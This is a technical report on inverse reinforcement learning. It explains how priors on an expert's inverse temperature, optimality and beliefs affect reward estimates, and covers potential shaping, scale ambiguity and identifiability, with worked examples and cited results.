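# Priors on the expert's parameters in inverse reinforcement learning

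## The reward, the expert's parameters and where a prior enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each step of behaviour, and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Engineers have since used IRL to train robots and self-driving cars on human examples. The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

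The observed agent is called "the expert", even if it performs badly. Its behaviour alone never determines its reward. Someone who walks past a bakery may dislike bread, may not have noticed the shop, or may believe it is shut. To infer that they dislike bread, an analyst has to assume something about how reliably they act on their preferences and what they believe. Quantities describing such reliability and beliefs are the expert's parameters. A prior over them is a probability distribution that the analyst chooses before looking at the data.

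### Values and a linear reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) for the next state, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward with every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the discounted reward it earns on average:

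V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its action values, Q∗, satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation:

Q∗(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max_a′ Q∗(s′,a′) ]

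A table with a separate reward for every state and action soon becomes too large to estimate. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) instead takes the reward to be a linear combination of known features, R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a). For a commuter, the features φ might be minutes on the road, fuel burned and whether the sea is in view. The reward weights w, which IRL tries to recover, determine how the features trade off against one another. The value of any fixed policy π is then also linear in w. It equals w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average.

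### The probability of a demonstration

If the expert never erred, a single slip in the data would rule out the true reward. The standard remedy is the Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

π(a|s; w, β) = exp(β Q∗(s,a; w)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q∗(s,a′; w))

The inverse temperature β controls how reliably the expert picks the higher-valued action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the expert picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and more than 99% at β = 5.

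β need not measure irrationality. Rawat and Rust trace how economists derived the same choice rule for an agent that always takes the best action. In their model, each action's value includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the observer sees Boltzmann choices with β = 1/σ. A third derivation gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the shock model and the bonus model imply identical behaviour, so they cannot be distinguished from demonstrations, however many there are. Both models differ from the formula above because their action values come from a smoothed Bellman equation that allows for the randomness of later choices. An expert who follows Q∗ makes errors but plans as if all its later choices will be optimal.

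A set of demonstrations D is a list of state-action pairs (s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ). Its likelihood is the product of the choice probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is easier to work with:

log P(D | w, β) = Σ_t [ β Q∗(s_t,a_t; w) − log Σ_a′ exp(β Q∗(s_t,a′; w)) ]

This expression omits the environment's transition probabilities. They are part of the full probability of the data, but they do not depend on w or β, so they cancel in Bayes' rule, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) show in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*.

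### Four kinds of expert parameter

Inverse temperature is only one of the things an analyst may have to assume. The literature works with four.

- The inverse temperature, β. A commuter who knows the faster road still takes the slower one on some mornings, and β sets how often.
- The policy parameters, θ, which fix the expert's policy within some chosen family. A driver who drifts from the centre of the lane turns the wheel back by so many degrees per metre of drift, and that ratio is a component of θ.
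- The policy optimality, ε, which is the most value the policy gives up, from any starting state, against the best policy for the expert's own reward. A shopper content with any basket within £2 of the cheapest has an ε of £2.
- The internal model, meaning the expert's own beliefs about how actions change the environment. Some people turn a thermostat to 30 degrees because they think the room will warm up faster. An observer who credits them with a correct understanding of thermostats will conclude that they like very hot rooms.

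The first three are alternative ways to describe the expert's policy, and a model normally starts from one of them. The internal model can be combined with any of the three. It is also the easiest to mistake for the reward, since a high reward and a falsely optimistic belief can both make an action look attractive. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason for putting a prior on the expert's beliefs.

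### A prior is a penalty

Let η stand for whichever expert parameters a model contains. Bayes' rule gives the joint posterior, the distribution over reward weights and expert parameters together after the data are in:

p(w, η | D) = P(D | w, η) p(w, η) / P(D)

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the pair (w, η) at which this is highest. P(D) does not involve w or η, so it drops out of the search. Suppose that the prior treats w and η as independent, and that the prior on η is Gaussian with mean η₀ and variance 1/λ. Taking logarithms, the MAP estimate maximises

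log P(D | w, η) + log p(w) − (λ/2)(η − η₀)²

This is ordinary maximum likelihood with a penalty on the squared distance from η₀, weighted by the prior strength λ. A flat prior adds no penalty because its logarithm is constant. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, penalises the absolute distance instead. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general effect as regularisation, meaning that the prior keeps a few data points from pulling the estimate far from the truth.

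An analyst who uses a flat prior to avoid assuming anything about β still has to choose the scale on which it is flat. A prior that is flat in β puts as much probability between 1 and 2 as between 101 and 102, while one that is flat in log β puts as much between 1 and 2 as between 100 and 200. The two priors give the same MAP estimate only if the likelihood is sharp enough to outweigh the difference between them.

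Penalties need not be quadratic either. Wei and colleagues score an internal model by the log probability it assigns to the transitions in the demonstrations, and multiply that score by λ. A large λ expresses confidence that the expert understands the environment. This is an odd prior because it uses the same demonstrations as the likelihood, but it functions as one in the objective.

Researchers disagree about whether the peak of the posterior is the right summary. Choi and Kim's 2011 paper, *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for the peak over the posterior mean, using a chain of five states as an example. One action usually moves the agent right, towards a large reward at the far end, and the other sends it back to the start. The expert always chooses to go right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean was a reward for which the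 best action in the first state is to stay near the start, because the mean averages over many rewards that contradict the data. The peak, or MAP, reward reproduced the expert's policy. The counterargument is that when a posterior has several separate peaks, no single one represents it, and the highest may be narrow.

### Reward first or policy first

The joint prior p(w, η) is where assumptions about the expert meet assumptions about the reward, and there are two ways to build it. Writing π for the expert's policy:

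reward first: p(w, π) = p(w) p(π | w)

policy first: p(w, π) = p(π) p(w | π)

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis take the first approach, drawing a reward and then a policy suited to it. With a Boltzmann policy, the second step reduces to drawing β, since w and β together determine every choice probability.

The same two researchers reversed the order in a companion paper. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, call a parametric form such as the Boltzmann policy "rather awkward and hard to justify" and find it more natural to ask how close to optimal the expert is. They begin with a prior over policies and update it on the demonstrations, with no mention of reward. For each policy π and each tolerance ε they then collect the rewards under which π is ε-optimal, that is, under which it loses less than ε from every state:

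max_s [ V∗(s) − V^π(s) ] < ε

They place a probability distribution over the rewards in that set, and average over ε using a prior on optimality and over π using the updated beliefs about the policy.

Any joint distribution over rewards and policies can be factored with either one first, but the analyst's choice of which factors to specify can make a large difference. Suppose that an expert has two possible policies, mostly motorway and mostly coast road, and that there are ten candidate rewards, nine of which fit only the motorway policy and one only the coast road. An analyst who starts with the rewards and treats all ten as equally likely gives the coastal reward a prior probability of 10%. One who starts with the policies and treats both as equally likely gives it 50%. If the demonstrations are three times as probable under the coast-road policy, the first analyst ends at 25% and the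 second at 75%, even though both saw the same drives and treated their initial options as equally likely.

### Ramachandran and Amir, and the β that nobody estimated

Ramachandran and Amir began the Bayesian treatment of IRL in 2007 with *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which puts a prior on the reward. They proposed a uniform prior for an analyst who knows nothing about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states should have negligible reward, and a Beta prior, with its mass at the two extremes, for planning problems with a few valuable goals. For adventure games, they used an Ising prior to link the rewards of neighbouring states. They also proved that Ng and Russell's earlier method, which has no explicit prior, returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

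Ramachandran and Amir gave the expert much less attention than the reward. Their likelihood contains a confidence parameter, which they call α and this report calls β. In a footnote they concede that the probability of the evidence should be conditional on this parameter too, but say it is simpler to treat it as "just a parameter of the distribution", so the user has to supply its value. They tested the method on two simulated experts, a learning algorithm stopped short of the optimum and a planner that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither was a Boltzmann agent, yet the method recovered rewards and policies with smaller errors than Ng and Russell's. This suggests that a rough model of the expert can be useful, but it doesn't show that the chosen value of β did no harm.

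Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the 2007 likelihood ad hoc and thought it the weakest point of the approach. One weakness is that Ramachandran and Amir don't specify the normalising constant they divide by, and they drop it in their proof that the sampler converges quickly. This divisor is a sum over actions that depends on the reward, and without it a reward could gain probability just by raising the value of every action. Choi and Kim wrote the sum out in full, which is the form above.

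Recent papers still set β by hand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) extends Bayesian IRL to raw video-game images, but its prior covers only the reward, and β is a given coefficient. The experts in its grid worlds act with β = 2. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) adopts the 2007 likelihood directly. Kang sets the temperature to 1 by convention.

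Fixing β is equivalent to putting an infinitely strong prior on it. Under a Gaussian prior on β with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, so that λ = 100, the log prior density is 50 lower at β = 3 than at β = 2. The demonstrations would have to be about 5 × 10²¹ times more probable at 3 than at 2 to offset that difference. As λ increases, the penalty for any given departure from 2 grows without limit. In the limit, the prior is a spike at 2, and the joint posterior is just the posterior over w with β fixed at 2. Similarly, assuming a flawless expert puts all the prior probability on ε = 0, and assuming that the expert knows the true transition probabilities puts all of it on one internal model. An analyst who fixes a parameter also loses any warning that the value was wrong, because the spread of the posterior over w no longer includes uncertainty about that parameter.

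How much this matters depends on how sensitive w is to the prior. An experiment by Choi and Kim gives a first indication, though it varied the prior on the reward, not on the expert. In a 24 × 24 grid world with 36 reward weights, they compared MAP estimates under a flat prior and under the Gaussian prior from which they had drawn the true weights. The Gaussian prior cut the distance between true and estimated weights about fivefold, from 4.45 to 0.83, but the resulting policies were almost equally good, falling short of the expert's value by 0.13 with the flat prior and 0.16 with the Gaussian. A prior on the expert affects w less directly, through the likelihood. For instance, doubling β and halving w leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged.

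## What demonstrations can identify, and what they leave open

An analyst with unlimited demonstrations would know the probability of every action in every state the expert visits, but still would not know the reward. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would determine it without any prior. An unidentified direction is a way of changing several parameters together that leaves the probability of every demonstration unchanged. Along such a direction, the estimate depends only on the prior. Some of these directions change only the timing of rewards. Others change how much the expert seems to care about an outcome, or whether it seems to want the outcome at all.

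### Potential shaping

Suppose a commuter is either at home or at the office, and nothing they do carries any reward. Now suppose they get a reward of 9 for travelling to the office, a penalty of 1 for every further step they stay there, and a penalty of 10 for going home. At γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties for staying forever add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which cancels the reward for travelling there. Going home straight after arriving brings a discounted penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which also cancels it. The same holds for any length of stay, so the new rewards give the commuter no reason to change their behaviour.

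This is an example of potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, known as the potential, and add its discounted expected change to the reward:

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ Φ(s′) | s,a ] − Φ(s)

For the commuter, Φ is 10 at the office and 0 at home. The central theorem on identification in IRL is that, with the environment, γ and β fixed, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar proved a version for economists' discrete choice models in 2002. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gave the corresponding result for agents with a bonus for randomness, and Kang restates both in one notation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions, where rewards can also differ on sets of probability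 zero.

The proof is short. In the smoothed Bellman equation, the value of a state is a soft maximum over its actions:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s,a ],  V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s,a))

Subtract Φ(s) from every action value in state s. The soft maximum V(s) then falls by Φ(s) as well. Putting the lowered values into the equation for the shaped reward gives

R̃(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) − Φ(s′) ] = R(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] − Φ(s) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

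So Q − Φ solves the equation for R̃. It is the only solution because each application of the equation multiplies the gap between any two candidates by at most γ. The Boltzmann policy depends only on differences between action values in the same state, and subtracting Φ does not change those differences.

For the other direction, start from the policy. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula and rearranging gives

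R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s,a ]

Substituting any function V into this formula gives one reward that explains the policy π. Two rewards with the same policy can therefore differ only in their choice of V, and this difference is a shaping term. Both halves of the argument also hold for a Boltzmann policy built on Q∗, because an ordinary maximum shifts in the same way as a soft one.

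The theorem also gives the number of reward dimensions that the policy leaves undetermined. An environment with 25 states and 5 actions has 125 separate rewards. The policy supplies four free probabilities per state, or 100 numbers, which leaves 25 dimensions undetermined, one for the potential of each state. One of those dimensions is the overall level of reward, because a potential that is equal in every state adds the same constant to every reward.

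None of this matters for predicting what the commuter will do in the same environment, but it matters once the environment changes. If the railway closes, setting out for the office leaves the commuter at home. With no rewards, they are indifferent between setting out and staying in. With the shaped rewards, they collect 9 for every attempt, worth 90 over time, so an analyst who had recovered the shaped version would confidently make the absurd prediction that the commuter will keep setting out forever.

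### When linear features remove the ambiguity

A linear reward, R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), excludes most shaping terms. Two weight vectors w and w′ yield the same policy only if (w − w′)·φ(s,a) is a shaping term for some potential. If the only combination of the features with that form is the one with all weights zero, then w is identifiable once β is known.

A small set of well-chosen features will usually pass this test, but some popular features fail it. A constant feature, such as a fixed penalty per step in a task that never ends, is a shaping term, so demonstrations do not constrain its weight. The same is true of a feature for discounted progress towards a goal, which designers often add because it helps a learning agent find the goal sooner without changing the best policy.

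Rewards that depend only on the state can also be unidentifiable. Kang shows that they are identifiable up to a constant if and only if no non-constant potential has a shaping term that depends on the state alone. For example, suppose a piece on a chessboard has to move to an adjacent square, and hence to the other colour, at every step. If it received a bonus on black squares, its behaviour could not reveal the bonus, because it would stand on black every second step whatever it did. If the piece could also stay put, an observer could detect the bonus.

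An analyst can test a set of features before collecting any demonstrations, using a method from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). The analyst simulates an agent that acts at random and records, for each run, how much more of each feature its actions brought than the agent could have expected on average. The average products of these surpluses, multiplied by β, form a matrix of second derivatives (a Hessian) that measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in w. Demonstrations cannot identify w along directions with zero curvature, however many are collected. Villin and colleagues prove that these directions are the same for every value of w, so it is enough to simulate the random agent, whose w is zero. Besides shaping, the only source of zero curvature they find is reward in states that the agent cannot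 reach.

Where the curvature is small but not zero, w is identifiable in principle, but the analyst will need many demonstrations to estimate it.

### Scale

Even features that pass the test leave one direction open if β is unknown. Multiplying w by a positive number k multiplies every action value by k, so

(β/k) Q∗(s,a; kw) = β Q∗(s,a; w)

The Boltzmann policy depends on w and β only through their product, so for any k > 0, the pair (kw, β/k) fits any set of demonstrations exactly as well as (w, β). A commuter who takes the faster road on 88% of mornings may care a lot about time but choose carelessly, or care half as much but choose more carefully, with β twice as high.

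Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that this ambiguity is separate from shaping. Shaping adds something to the reward, while a change of scale multiplies it, and results that remove one ambiguity do not remove the other. They study a competitive game between two imperfect players, a setting where earlier methods assumed the analyst knew how random the players were.

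An analyst who fixes β at the wrong value gets weights of the wrong size, as Villin and colleagues show in an appendix on misspecified experts. If an expert with weights w acts with inverse temperature β_E and the analyst assumes β, the demonstrations are exactly those of an expert with inverse temperature β and weights (β_E/β)w. For example, if β_E = 2 and the analyst assumes β = 1, the expert's preferences will appear twice as strong as they are.

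They also show that, judged by the true weights and the assumed β, the expert's own behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to (β_E/β − 1)². A 10% error in β multiplies the constant by 0.01, and setting β to half of β_E multiplies it by 1. This shortfall carries over to the learned reward, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. The bound assumes that the mismatch is small enough for the curvature to stay roughly constant, so it is a poor guide to large errors.

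Whether the scale matters depends on how the analyst uses w. To predict the same expert in a new environment, they can use the recovered weights with the β they assumed, because the scale errors in the two cancel. To train a robot that optimises perfectly, they don't need the scale, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy. But comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires the scale, as does adding a new reward term in fixed units, such as a penalty for collisions.

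### The whole decision procedure

Shaping and scale are ambiguities within the Boltzmann model. An analyst who does not assume that model or any other has to infer both the rewards and how the expert turns them into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

A planner is a rule that takes a reward and returns a policy. Any behaviour is compatible with many pairs of planner and reward, including some degenerate ones.

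- She may want nothing. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner returns the policy we observe whatever the reward is.
- She may be perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does in each situation and 0 for doing anything else.
- She may be perfectly anti-rational. Her reward is −1 for what she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner always picks the worst available action.

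These pairs fit the demonstrations perfectly but have completely conflicting implications for what would be good for her. More observation doesn't help, even in new environments, because each planner covers every environment she could be in. This ambiguity is worse than the one caused by reward shaping, which the right change of environment can resolve.

A prior that favours simple explanations would tend to rank the realistic pair below the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for a compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, because running the planner on its reward yields the policy. The degenerate pairs come very close to that minimum, since each consists of the policy plus a few fixed lines of code. A realistic account of the woman would also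 have to record which of her habits reflect her tastes and which are lapses of attention, so it is probably longer. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a preference from its opposite, because reversing the sign in both the planner and the reward adds only a few lines.

The reversed pair has a counterpart in the Boltzmann model. Replacing (w, β) with (−w, −β) in the smoothed Bellman equation leaves the policy unchanged, which is the scale ambiguity with k = −1. Restricting β to positive numbers rules this out. Few people would object to that restriction, but it is an assumption about the expert that no demonstration could support.

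The result applies only to an analyst who assumes nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning preferences requires some normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply, not that it is hopeless.

Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated demonstrators with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the analyst knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

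Known tasks eliminate the degenerate explanations, because neither a planner that ignores rewards nor one that seeks the worst outcome can account for someone who heads for a known reward wherever it lies. In the experiment, learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated the planning that an exact algorithm would do, and the loss from this approximation was much larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle course between flexible learning and relying on known facts about human biases. Their negative finding concerns the networks of 2019 rather than the principle, so better approximations could reverse it, but the method would still need known tasks or near-optimal demonstrators.

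### Watching the expert under different conditions

Better data or assumptions about the reward can resolve some ambiguities, with no belief about the expert beyond the Boltzmann model. Changing the environment helps resolve the ambiguity from shaping, because a shaping term that cancels out under one discount factor or set of transitions generally does not cancel under another. At γ = 0.5, the commuter's charges for staying at the office forever are worth only 1, compared with a payment of 9 for going, so an observer would now see the commuter hurry to work. In practice, an experimenter can change the effective discount factor by changing the chance that the task ends after each step.

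Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, recover it up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* explains "sufficiently different" in terms of potentials. According to that 2022 paper, identification fails if one potential Φ in the first environment and another potential Ψ in the second change the reward in the same way:

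γ₁ E₁[ Φ(s′) | s,a ] − Φ(s) = γ₂ E₂[ Ψ(s′) | s,a ] − Ψ(s)  for every s and a

With n states, this is a system of linear equations in 2n unknowns. Constant potentials always solve it, so a constant in the reward remains undetermined. The rest of the reward is identifiable if there are no other solutions, which requires the system to have rank 2n − 1. The example of the chess piece that has to change square colour with every move does not meet this condition even under two different discount factors, because the piece still cannot influence when it stands on black. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem for several experts who share a reward but act under different conditions.

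These theorems take the environments as given and the expert's policy as known. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the analyst choose the environments in which the expert acts. In one of their examples, an expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. Repeated demonstrations in the same maze reveal only the nearest goal. They chose each new maze as the one where they expected their current estimate to do worst, and after three rounds they had located all three goals and most of the lava.

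Villin and colleagues have since added guarantees on how many demonstrations this takes. After a warm-up that cycles through all the available environments, their method chooses the one that gives the most information about poorly known directions of w. They tested it on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, collecting 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments, and measured the worst loss of value across 1,000 unseen environments. One baseline was behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's choices without inferring a reward.

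| How the learner used the demonstrations | Loss, evenly varied training set | Loss, unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL, a single environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning, a single environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

When the training environments differed evenly from one another, nearly all of the improvement came from having several of them, and how the learner chose hardly mattered. Active choice helped when many of the environments were near-duplicates. The last two rows show how ambiguity can hurt transfer. With a single environment, the reward that IRL recovered transferred slightly worse than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, although the main argument for inferring a reward is that it should transfer better.

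The method also favoured mazes that the expert couldn't solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

Even demonstrations from many environments and discount factors cannot identify the scale of w, because the pairs (w, β) and (kw, β/k) give the same predictions in all of them. Villin and colleagues assume that the analyst knows β.

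### Restricting the reward

If the analyst can't vary the environment, they can rule out some rewards in advance. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. In the best-known example, Rust's model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the fixed action is replacement, and the analyst supplies its cost. Kang shows how the fixed reward determines the others. The logarithm of the odds between any action and the fixed one gives the difference between their values. The Bellman equation for the fixed action then contains only one unknown function, V, and has a unique solution. Once V is known, the analyst can compute every remaining reward.

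Kang describes this step as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it still allows any pattern of choices. That is right for the environment the data come from, but in a different environment, a wrong value for the fixed action leads to the same kind of error as in the example of the commuter's closed railway. The analyst should therefore have evidence for the value chosen.

Machine learning researchers have more often assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Adversarial IRL (Fu et al., 2017) trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and builds the classifier's score from a state reward plus a shaping term in the hope that training will separate the two. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the score equals log π(a|s), which adds nothing to what the demonstrations already contain. The score can be split correctly into reward and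 shaping term only if four conditions hold: the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. Otherwise, the shaping ambiguity returns.

Another option is to look for the reward with the least structure that still explains the policy. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) apply this to rewards that change over time, as when an animal explores, becomes thirsty and then goes home. The ambiguity is even larger for these rewards because the potential can differ at every time step. They consider two assumptions and set β to 1 throughout.

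Under the sparsity assumption, the reward changes as few times as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and extends each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy in it, which provably gives the minimum number of switches. Under the rank assumption, the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few unknown features, so a matrix of rewards with one column per time step has low rank. Minimising the rank is intractable, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. Either assumption recovers the true reward only if that reward is simpler than every other candidate.

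They tested the sparsity assumption on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five switches. The algorithm found every switch when given the expert's exact policy. From demonstrations, it still found all five with 8 million trajectories, but it found only 3.5 on average with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. It needs so many trajectories because it depends on log π(a|s), and estimating the logarithm of a small probability takes many observations. The algorithm never reported more switches than there were.

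To test the rank assumption, they measured how well a reward learned from the exact policy transferred to new environments. They learned the reward in an open grid, moved it to a grid with barriers, and scored the resulting policy by the average log-likelihood it gave to the true expert's behaviour there. It scored −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a standard method that assumes a constant reward. In a second grid with "sticky" squares, the figures were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.328. The standard method had the advantage of being given the true features, but its assumption of a constant reward was false in this test.

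### Fixing the length of w

One extra piece of information removes the scale ambiguity, because the ambiguity involves a single number. Virk and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖. In their games, the log-odds between two of a player's actions equal β times the difference in expected payoff. If payoffs are linear in known features, the log-odds are linear in βw, which ordinary least squares can estimate. With ‖w‖ = 1, the length of the estimate is β and its direction is w. An estimate of βw for a single expert can be separated into β and w in the same way.

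They prove that w and β are both identifiable if and only if the differences in features between actions have full rank and the players do not choose uniformly at random. Full rank ensures that every combination of weights affects the players' choices, while uniformly random choices reveal nothing about payoffs. If the rank condition fails, the method returns a set of possible answers instead of one. When both conditions hold, the errors in w and β shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

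Their main experiment used random games with ten actions per player, five features, a true β of 0.5 and 10,000 observed plays. They compared their estimator with an existing method that takes β as given, and averaged the errors over 50 trials.

| β used by the analyst | Error in w | Length of w if only the scale is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated, with ‖w‖ = 1 known | 0.124 | 1 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.140 | 1 |
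| 1 (twice the true value) | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 (half the true value) | 1.045 | 2 |

The errors in the last two rows are almost exactly what we would expect from the scale ambiguity. Doubling β halves the estimate of w, putting it 0.5 from the truth, and halving β doubles the estimate, putting it 1 away. The estimated direction of w must therefore have been about right in both cases. The estimator in the first row did slightly better than the method with the correct β, but only the former was given the true length of w.

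So the normalisation requires knowing ‖w‖ instead of β, and ‖w‖ seems no easier for an analyst to find out. Few people could say how strong a commuter's preferences are in absolute terms. In most applications, ‖w‖ = 1 will be a convention that defines the unit of reward, and the resulting β will be relative to that unit. Virk and colleagues tested assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. The estimate of 1/β was off by the same factor as the length, while the estimated direction of w remained accurate throughout.

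## What a stronger prior does to the estimate

How far a prior pulls the estimate depends on how much information the demonstrations carry about the same quantity. Suppose that an analyst puts a Gaussian prior with mean η₀ and strength λ on a quantity η, and that n demonstrated choices would by themselves give the estimate η̂. If each choice contributes information I, meaning the average curvature of its log-likelihood, the MAP estimate is roughly a weighted average:

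η_MAP ≈ (λη₀ + nIη̂) / (λ + nI)

If η is identifiable, I is positive and the prior counts as much as λ/I extra choices. For an expert who takes the better of two actions 88% of the time, each choice provides about 0.42 units of information about log βw. A prior on log βw with λ = 100 is then equivalent to 238 choices. It has 70% of the weight in the estimate after 100 observed choices and 2% after 10,000. A stronger fixed prior delays the point at which the data dominate but cannot prevent it.

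Along an unidentified direction, I is zero, so the formula reduces to λη₀/λ = η₀ for any n and λ. A weak prior therefore determines the estimate there as completely as a strong one, and λ affects only the width of the posterior. The prior gives the analyst an estimate but does not make the reward identifiable. Two analysts with different values of η₀ would reach different estimates from the same unlimited demonstrations, and no further demonstration could show which of them was right.

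Econometricians and statisticians met this problem long before IRL researchers did. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) observed that a Bayesian analysis of an unidentified model is always possible with a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1), but that the data leave the distribution of some quantities unchanged. With an improper prior, the analysis can fail. For example, if the priors on log w and log β were both flat over all real numbers, the posterior would spread evenly along an infinite line of (w, β) pairs, with no median and no single peak.

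Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, describes the limit that the posterior approaches as data accumulate. The identified quantities converge to their true values, and everything else keeps its prior distribution conditional on those values. Learning βw can therefore change an analyst's beliefs about w a great deal, but only through the relationship between w and βw already in the prior.

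### One choice and two unknowns

Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by w, and takes the better one 88% of the time. The log-odds are about 2, so βw is about 2. We assume this product is known exactly, as it would be after unlimited choices. The analyst's priors on log w and log β are Gaussian with mean 0, with variance 1 for log w and 1/λ for log β. Both w and β therefore have a prior median of 1, and the 95% prior interval for w is 0.14 to 7.1.

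The data impose one equation, log w + log β = log 2. Given that equation, log w is Gaussian with mean λ/(1+λ) × log 2 and variance 1/(1+λ), so the posterior median of w is 2 to the power λ/(1+λ).

| Standard deviation of log β in the prior | λ | Posterior median of w | 95% interval for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.63 to 2.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.35 to 5.65 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 0.17 to 6.88 |

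In the first row, the prior holds β so close to 1 that w accounts for nearly the whole product. In the last row, β is free to move and w stays near its own prior median. Loosening the prior on β therefore makes the estimate of w depend more on the prior on w, not more on the demonstrations. Only the ratio of the two priors' strengths affects the median. If both priors in the middle row were 10,000 times weaker, the median would still be 1.41, but the interval would be far wider.

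In this example, the combination log w − λ log β is one of Poirier's unchanged quantities. It is independent of log βw under the prior, so the data don't change its distribution. At λ = 100 it consists almost entirely of log β, and at λ = 0.11 mostly of log w.

Now suppose the true values are β = 4 and w = 0.5. Their product is 2, exactly as observed. The analyst with the strong prior reports an interval for w of 1.63 to 2.41, and on the log scale the true value is almost 14 standard deviations from the centre. After only 100 choices the interval would have been about 1.4 to 2.8, so more data have made the analyst more confident of a wrong answer. With λ = 1, the interval contains 0.5 but is too wide to be of much use. If the true values had been β = 1.1 and w = 1.82, the strong prior would have given the best answer of the three.

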